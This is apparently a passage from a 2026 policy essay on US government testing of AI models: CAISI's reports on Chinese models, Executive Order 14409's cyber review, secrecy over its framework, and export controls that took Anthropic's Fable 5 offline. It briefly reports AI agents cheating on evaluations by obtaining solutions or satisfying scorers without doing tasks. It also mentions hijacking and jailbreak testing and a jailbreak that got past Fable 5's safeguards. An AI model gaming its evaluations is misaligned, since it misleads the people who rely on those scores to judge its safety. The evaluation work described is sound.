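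Lutnick's summary overstated the results. CAISI reprinted many of the scores that December in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The comparison depends a lot on which American model one picks. GPT-5 was well ahead of V3.1 in cyber tasks and somewhat ahead in mathematics. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics benchmarks, by 86% to 82% and 78% to 67%, and the two were almost level on graduate-level science questions.

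V3.1 is most naturally compared with gpt-oss because both are open-weight models that anyone can download and run. V3.1 did better on six of the eight capability benchmarks in the December table, including software engineering, where it solved 55% of tasks and gpt-oss solved 43%. The American model, gpt-oss, did better only on the two cyber benchmarks. A company choosing an open-weight model in 2025 would have had little reason to conclude that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", as Lutnick put it.

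The cost claim was also narrow. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American models, but the 35% figure came from a comparison with a single American model, GPT-5-mini.

The security results are more worrying, particularly those on hijacking. A business that builds an email assistant on an easily hijacked model puts its customers at risk, even if it means no harm. The jailbreak results are less useful for judging the risk of deliberate misuse because, as CAISI later noted, anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. R1-0528 and gpt-oss are both open-weight, so a determined criminal wouldn't need a jailbreak to misuse either.

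In its later evaluations, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own rented servers rather than querying the developers' services. These evaluations fairly represent what a business gets when it downloads a Chinese model, but they do not test DeepSeek's own app. CAISI warned in its GLM-5.2 report that tests of the developers' services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. American closed models, by contrast, come with any protections their developers have added around the model.

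### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Few people were using the model a month after its release, when it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

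CAISI first quantified the gap between the US and China in AI when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method, item response theory, which comes from the scoring of school exams. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

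Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

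OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The estimated lag is based on this comparison.

The individual scores are much less even than a single number suggests:

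| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
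| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, yet its overall rating is about 200 points lower. Most of the difference comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 strongly influences the overall rating because it is the only benchmark of abstract reasoning in the table. CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time.

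CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results, which would guard against choosing tests that favour American models. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The mathematics tests can't reveal much of a gap between models, because they all score close to 100%.

I find this answer mostly convincing. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, so developers have less opportunity to train on them, and V4 did badly on both. The lag in cybersecurity and unfamiliar programming work is probably real. But "eight months behind" is an average over very different subjects, so it doesn't show that V4 was eight months behind in mathematics.

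The cost comparison reversed the 2025 result. V4 was cheaper than its closest American match, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this finding, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply producing the results Lutnick would have liked.

CAISI's next report was also less one-sided. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and on cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, then four months old. It scored 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and this raised the model's scores by 5–10%.

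The results on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the model worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The second test matters more because developers can train a model to resist known attacks. NIST has made the same point, writing that security evaluations have to keep changing.

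GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without saying that the purpose was malicious. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

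In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after its release and before its weights were public. They tested only its cyber abilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on an exploit development benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark, so small differences between reports don't mean much. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in an average of 20.

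The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took as evidence that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and there was no penalty for triggering alarms.

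AI agents sometimes cheat on such tests, so their scores can be too high unless someone checks how the agents earned them. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search its evaluation records, and NIST reports that the tool found several examples of cheating. Some agents had obtained the solution, and others had satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the task.

### Are results on American models private?

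When NIST announced its count of more than 40 evaluations, CAISI had published three reports, covering five Chinese models. Even if the count includes all five, at least 35 evaluations had no detailed CAISI report of their own. The two reports in July 2026 were also about Chinese models and came out after CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing in June.

CAISI has said little about its work with American developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes security problems in the two companies' systems in a few general sentences and refers readers to the companies' own posts. This left the companies, which had the most to lose from bad publicity, to decide how much detail the public got.

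The office has made test results public before. In late 2024, when it was called AISI, it worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and NIST still lists both tests. Both companies had given access voluntarily, so results can be published under a voluntary agreement.

The reports on Chinese models do include a good deal about American models, which CAISI uses for comparison. In an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 57% on exploit development with its outer safeguards off, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. A reader worried about cyberattacks might reasonably find Mythos Preview's score more alarming. But CAISI uses it to show how far behind GLM-5.2 is and doesn't discuss what it means for the safety of Mythos Preview.

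Some of the difference has innocent explanations. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and gave no such instruction for American ones. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission, but it needs an American developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it would also help attackers. The Chinese models CAISI picked were also important. The UK AI Security Institute chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its own cyber comparison because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in that field at release.

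These reasons don't explain why CAISI has published no separate report on gpt-oss, which is American, open-weight and already in its data. They also don't explain why it couldn't write its own account of a flaw once the developer had fixed and publicly described it. Companies may be more willing to share unreleased models if they know bad results will stay private, and CAISI depends on their goodwill. I suspect this is a large part of the reason, though neither the centre nor the companies have said so.

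Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI, and told FedScoop that they typically got about half the questions right. The best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question could have a dangerous use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relationship.

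The centre still publishes guidance on methods, such as the draft on measuring uplift, which NIST is taking comments on until 22 February. This guidance will help other testers do better work, but it won't include results for particular American models.

### Staff, budget and leadership

CAISI is very small for the job. Its budget of $10 million a year would cover 40 people, at a rough guess of $250,000 each for pay, benefits and overheads, and leave nothing for computing. Leading AI companies pay good researchers far more than $250,000.

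Computing may be the smaller problem for many tests. In the attack on the simulated company network, the model could use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that it reads or writes) per attempt. That many tokens would cost about $350 even if all were billed at DeepSeek's list price for V4's output, the most expensive kind. It costs more to employ people who can build a realistic network, invent new attacks and work out whether an agent cheated.

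The timing of the reports suggests that CAISI is thinly staffed. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and the British institute assessed Kimi K3 in only a week, but based its overall cyber rating on a single benchmark. Testing several American models before release, at the same pace and in more depth, would require many more people.

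Recruitment has also become political. Collin Burns, who was director for only days in April 2026, had worked at Anthropic. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites a Washington Post report that the administration forced him out for this reason, because it was then in conflict with the company. Most people with recent experience of building frontier models gained it at a handful of companies. If CAISI staff can lose their jobs because of which company they used to work for, the centre will have trouble hiring the people it needs most.

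Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He was director when CAISI signed the May agreements, but Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that he resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman is now acting head while also running the rest of NIST.

CAISI can keep testing models without a permanent director, and it published two reports in the week of Fall's departure and the days before it. But a director would have to ask a company for earlier access, argue for publishing an awkward result or persuade Congress to provide more money. According to ABC News, OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests. Bills before Congress would establish CAISI in law, though its budget and leadership would still need attention.

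Other parts of the government have made important decisions about AI models without CAISI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for part of the month. 张 writes that CAISI played no central role, although it is the department's own office for testing such models.

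## How does model review work under the June 2026 executive order?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review for AI models with strong hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before selected companies get it. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but have not published them. By early October, officials had reportedly reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its test reports, but two reports on Chinese models came out in July.

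### Mythos and the postponed signing

The order was largely a response to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic at first held back a full release and let a limited group of companies and organisations use the model to look for vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also tested that April, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had observed. Because two companies had made the jump at about the same time, officials could hardly treat it as a problem with Anthropic alone.

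Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, met technology companies and their trade groups to discuss the danger. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was considering mandatory Pentagon tests for models that federal, state and local governments use. White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to get early access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order adopted something close to this approach and left out the mandatory Pentagon tests.

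Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May at a ceremony to which the White House had invited top AI executives, but he called it off hours beforehand. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR attributes this to concerns that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) that Trump feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June.

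It isn't clear how much the order changed during the delay. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the May draft, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describe the two as nearly identical. Pompilio compared the signed order with a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The best-known change is the cut in the review period to 30 days, from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. Officials may have made that cut before Trump postponed the signing, or it may be one of the few changes they made afterwards.

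The cut matters to anyone worried about China catching up. CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day wait would use up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, since a company can keep using its model internally while it waits.

Thirty days is tight but workable for the testers. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days and done a narrower assessment of Kimi K3 in a week. It would be harder to find a serious flaw, have the company fix it and test the fix within a month. The Congressional Research Service lists an overly short review period as one of the order's possible gaps.

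### Section 3 of the order

The review comes from Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The section gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, until 1 August (60 days) to set up the process. It required them to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department, but it doesn't mention CAISI.

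The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that scores above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Biden's reporting duty used a public threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so a developer could work out from its own training plans whether it would exceed it. With a secret benchmark, the developer has to ask. But a threshold based on ability is better targeted, because it can cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that doesn't.

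The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. The wording is somewhat unclear on whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or judging each model against it. Either way, the director would control which models are covered, and outsiders have no published standard for judging the decision.

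The NSA is a sensible choice for the technical work, because its staff know what a skilled attacker can do. But it also spies on foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do that. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives and for protection of companies' secrets, but the terms are in the unpublished framework.

CISA is a weaker partner. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

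Section 3 of the order gives the NSA no power to demand a copy of an unreleased model. Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, interprets the order as leaving no way to opt out of the NSA's oversight, which goes too far for unreleased models. The interpretation is plausible for models already on sale, since the NSA can test them as any other customer can.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers, covering three things:

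1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

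The period is counted back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, correctly describes access going first to the government, then to a narrow group of partners, then possibly to everyone else. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access should last, or set a minimum for the government's, so "up to" 30 days could mean two days.

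This closely resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview on its own initiative, except that the government now gets access first. The main difference is that officials also help choose who gets it next. They might favour rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, because another part of the order directs CISA to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Large software makers would also be obvious candidates, because one patch from them can protect millions of computers.

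Early access could be worth a lot of money to a security company or a bank, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and doesn't specify who prevails if the developer and the government disagree.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The clause stops officials from using Section 3 as the basis for a licence, but it does not limit their other legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic later that month.

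The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials leaked a company's secrets, the company would have to sue under another law.

Section 3 attaches no consequence to a bad result. There is a threshold for entering the review but no pass mark for leaving it.

### An example with dates

No dates are public for any real review, so this example is hypothetical. A company plans to give its new model to trusted partners on 2 November 2026 and to the public on 1 December.

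| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | The company asks whether its nearly finished model is covered, and the NSA starts running the benchmark | The company, which doesn't have to ask |
| 25 September | The model scores above the threshold and becomes a covered frontier model | The NSA director |
| 3 October | The government gets access, 30 days before the partners | The company, which could offer less time |
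| Mid-October | The two sides agree on partners, say a bank, a power company and a maker of operating systems | The company and the government together |
| 2 November | The partners get the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems | The company |
| 1 December | The public gets the model | The company |

The government has the model for 59 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, the government would get access on 1 November, only a day before the partners. A 90-day review ending on 2 November would have had to start on 4 August, quite possibly before the model was ready to test.

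Suppose the testers find on 20 October that the model can break into the control systems of a common type of power station. They tell the company, which might add safeguards, delay the release or bring in more power companies as partners. It could also release the model on 1 December as planned, and Section 3 would give officials no way to stop it.

If the model had scored below the threshold on 25 September, the review under the order would have ended that day. CAISI could still have tested the model under its own agreement with the company.

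### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August, but uninvited companies learned little about it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the leading developers had not seen the details on the morning of the meeting, so they may not have known how officials had used their comments.

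Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" clearly. This definition fits oddly with the order, whose only test is whether a model passes a threshold of cyber ability. "National security risks" could include much more than hacking, and "closed-source" excludes open-source models, which the order doesn't exempt.

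The same people said the government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several offices would take part in each review. The precautions address developers' reasonable fear of theft, since a copy of an unreleased model would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testers then examine something like the real product, with its safeguards in place, and don't waste time on flaws the company was going to fix anyway. But officials see each model late, when the company has already planned its launch and is least willing to change anything.

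Much else is still unknown. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process could tell which organisations would become trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Britain has a particular interest in this because its AI Security Institute tests many of the same models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that even some people at the meeting thought officials had given little guidance on how the reviews would work. Others there attributed this to the fact that the framework would change along with the technology.

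### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, as three people familiar with the policy confirmed in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios's sources said nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. But officials told the companies they might include open models later, according to Mitchell.

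There is a decent argument for the exemption. Open models have been less capable than the best closed ones, as the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed. Chinese developers are also unlikely to send their models to the NSA a month early, so an open-weight rule would mostly affect American companies competing with them, such as Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the meeting, which Nvidia staff attended. The company therefore had the chance to argue for the exemption, though that doesn't prove that Huang won it.

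The argument depends on open models staying behind closed ones. According to NIST, four closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company network before K3 did. The best of the four succeeded in seven out of ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

Early review is also most useful for open models, because a developer can't recall released weights. The UK AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. If an American developer trained an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the government would have strong reason to examine it before release, but under the framework as reported, it would not request the model. A better rule would apply the same cyber threshold to every model. Today's weaker open models would fall below that threshold, so they would not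 need an exemption.

### Who runs the reviews?

Formally, the NSA has the leading role. But in October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages the reviews. Officials had already used them for top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and "now Google". Curi doesn't name the models, say what the reviewers found, or mention Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

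The two accounts are compatible. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but the order says only that developers will give access to "the Federal Government". It doesn't specify which agency should receive the model, arrange the tests or talk to the company. Commerce could do all of that while the NSA supplies the benchmark and decides which models are covered. This would also fit the report that several offices take part in each review.

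Commerce was also the practical choice because its CAISI already had testing agreements with all three companies, while the NSA would have had to build those relationships from the start. Before the August meeting, Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, a company might notice little difference between a CAISI test and a review under the order, apart from the NSA's involvement and the choice of partners. However, no public account explicitly states that CAISI staff carry out the reviews.

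In June, the Wall Street Journal reported complaints from some officials that the order handed CAISI's existing work to a new group. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal called the order a win for Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

The administration is still divided. According to Curi, Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, are among those who have encouraged some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry more that it could slow developers down or protect the biggest companies from competition. A White House task force on AI now has 120 days to reconcile the two sides. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of the field.

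Commerce may also have less control in practice than on paper. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. A company whose model the NSA has designated could therefore be dealing with Commerce staff who answer to the White House, which would make it hard to tell who was responsible if a review went badly.

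### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing its results within the government.

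In May, the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The security concern is easier to understand for American models than for Chinese ones. Thieves could use a detailed report on an unreleased American model to decide which company to target, and criminals could use it to learn what to try once the model came out. But CAISI's detailed reports had all been about Chinese models, most of which anyone could already download and test. The halt therefore mainly threatened the reports that China hawks valued most.

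Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on these grounds. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he wrote that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He also argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests. Budd supported the NSA's role and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

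Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August. He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why its newest ones no longer measured propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*). The AI Action Plan had called for such measurements, and CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking had included them. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment lists no such results among its key findings, and the Kimi K3 tests covered only hacking.

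Those two assessments show that the pause was never complete, or that officials soon relaxed it. CAISI released the first on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report, and the second on 23 July, with an update on 12 August. By 8 November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. That seems true of reports on particular models, but it can't be true of all the centre's work, since it helped produce a chemistry benchmark in October and NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift in November. Reports on Chinese models resumed briefly, then apparently stopped again, and reports on American models have not resumed.

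### The dispute over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If its tasks became public, developers could train their models on them, even by accident, and the scores would mean little. Tasks based on unfixed flaws would also help attackers, and the choice of tasks might reveal the NSA's capabilities. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

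He has a point, because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official came close to conceding this to Axios, saying that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Defenders of the decision have also cited national security in general and the fact that the framework is still changing. Neither is a very convincing reason to withhold rules on who can apply, who reviews a model or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Agencies routinely publish draft rules and revise them later. Reporters also had many of the framework's main features within a day, so any foreign intelligence service presumably has them too.

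Critics of the secrecy include people who want stronger federal rules and people who usually want fewer. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants fewer rules and expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Thierer fears a de facto licensing system in which officials privately pressure companies and nobody can point to a broken rule. In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to release the framework "baffling".

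Secrecy also weakens a voluntary programme, because a company that wasn't at the August meeting can't judge what joining would require or how the government would protect its model. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that such companies might stay out because they knew too little. A published document matters most to a newer company with a surprisingly capable model, whose work the government knows least about, and least to the largest developers, which already had agreements with CAISI.

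Several people have tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request in August, arguing that the agencies involved had no executive privilege and that a final decision like this was plainly a public record. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in the case that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI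 Testing Framework*.

Keeping test results private also makes it harder for customers to compare models. Officials can fairly withhold the details of a working attack, but overall scores are much less dangerous to publish. The administration seems to agree, since the July report on Kimi K3 includes how far the best American models got in the same cyber tests. However, it gives their results as averages, so a hospital or bank choosing between models can't tell from those figures how any one of them did.

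One possible compromise is to have outside assessors with security clearances examine the benchmark and a sample of the reviews. They could then say publicly whether the tests were sound and whether officials had followed their own rules, without revealing any tasks or flaws. The administration already accepts a version of this idea for companies. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials see third-party audits, combined with direct reporting to company boards, as an alternative to traditional government oversight.

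The independence of outside assessors would depend on the terms of their appointment. The government decides who gets a clearance, and an administration that removed CAISI's director over a former employer might be just as selective about assessors. Outside assessors also would not help small developers decide whether to take part. For that, the White House would have to publish the procedure, which it could do without declassifying any of the benchmark.

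## Can a developer decline the review?

On paper, a developer can decline, because Executive Order 14409 doesn't require developers to submit a model and sets no penalty for those that refuse. But the government has other powers that can hurt a developer that refuses. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, although officials had helped test one of them before its release. The head of the bureau responsible later warned that other developers could face similar restrictions. The best-documented refusal so far concerned a request to withdraw a model, so it is still unclear what would happen to a developer that refused a test.

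### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Officials and reporters routinely call the review voluntary, which could mean any of the following:

- No law requires a developer to take part.
- The scheme itself has no penalty for refusing.
- The government doesn't use its other powers, such as export controls or purchasing, to push developers into taking part.

The review is voluntary in the first two senses. A developer that declines would lose the government's help in finding flaws but would not be fined.

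It is much harder to call the review voluntary in the last sense. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler's reply threatened a penalty for not taking part, although the order itself contains no such penalty.

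### The directive of 12 June

Companies knew about those tools because of what had happened to Anthropic. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it.

The government knew about Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

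On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

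Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. The company's side remembers a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic didn't comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers companies incorporated abroad and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to provide the models to a bank in London, a Canadian student in Boston, or some of its own engineers. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top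 AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

The letter didn't bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

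### What each side said

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave Anthropic no specific evidence of that risk.

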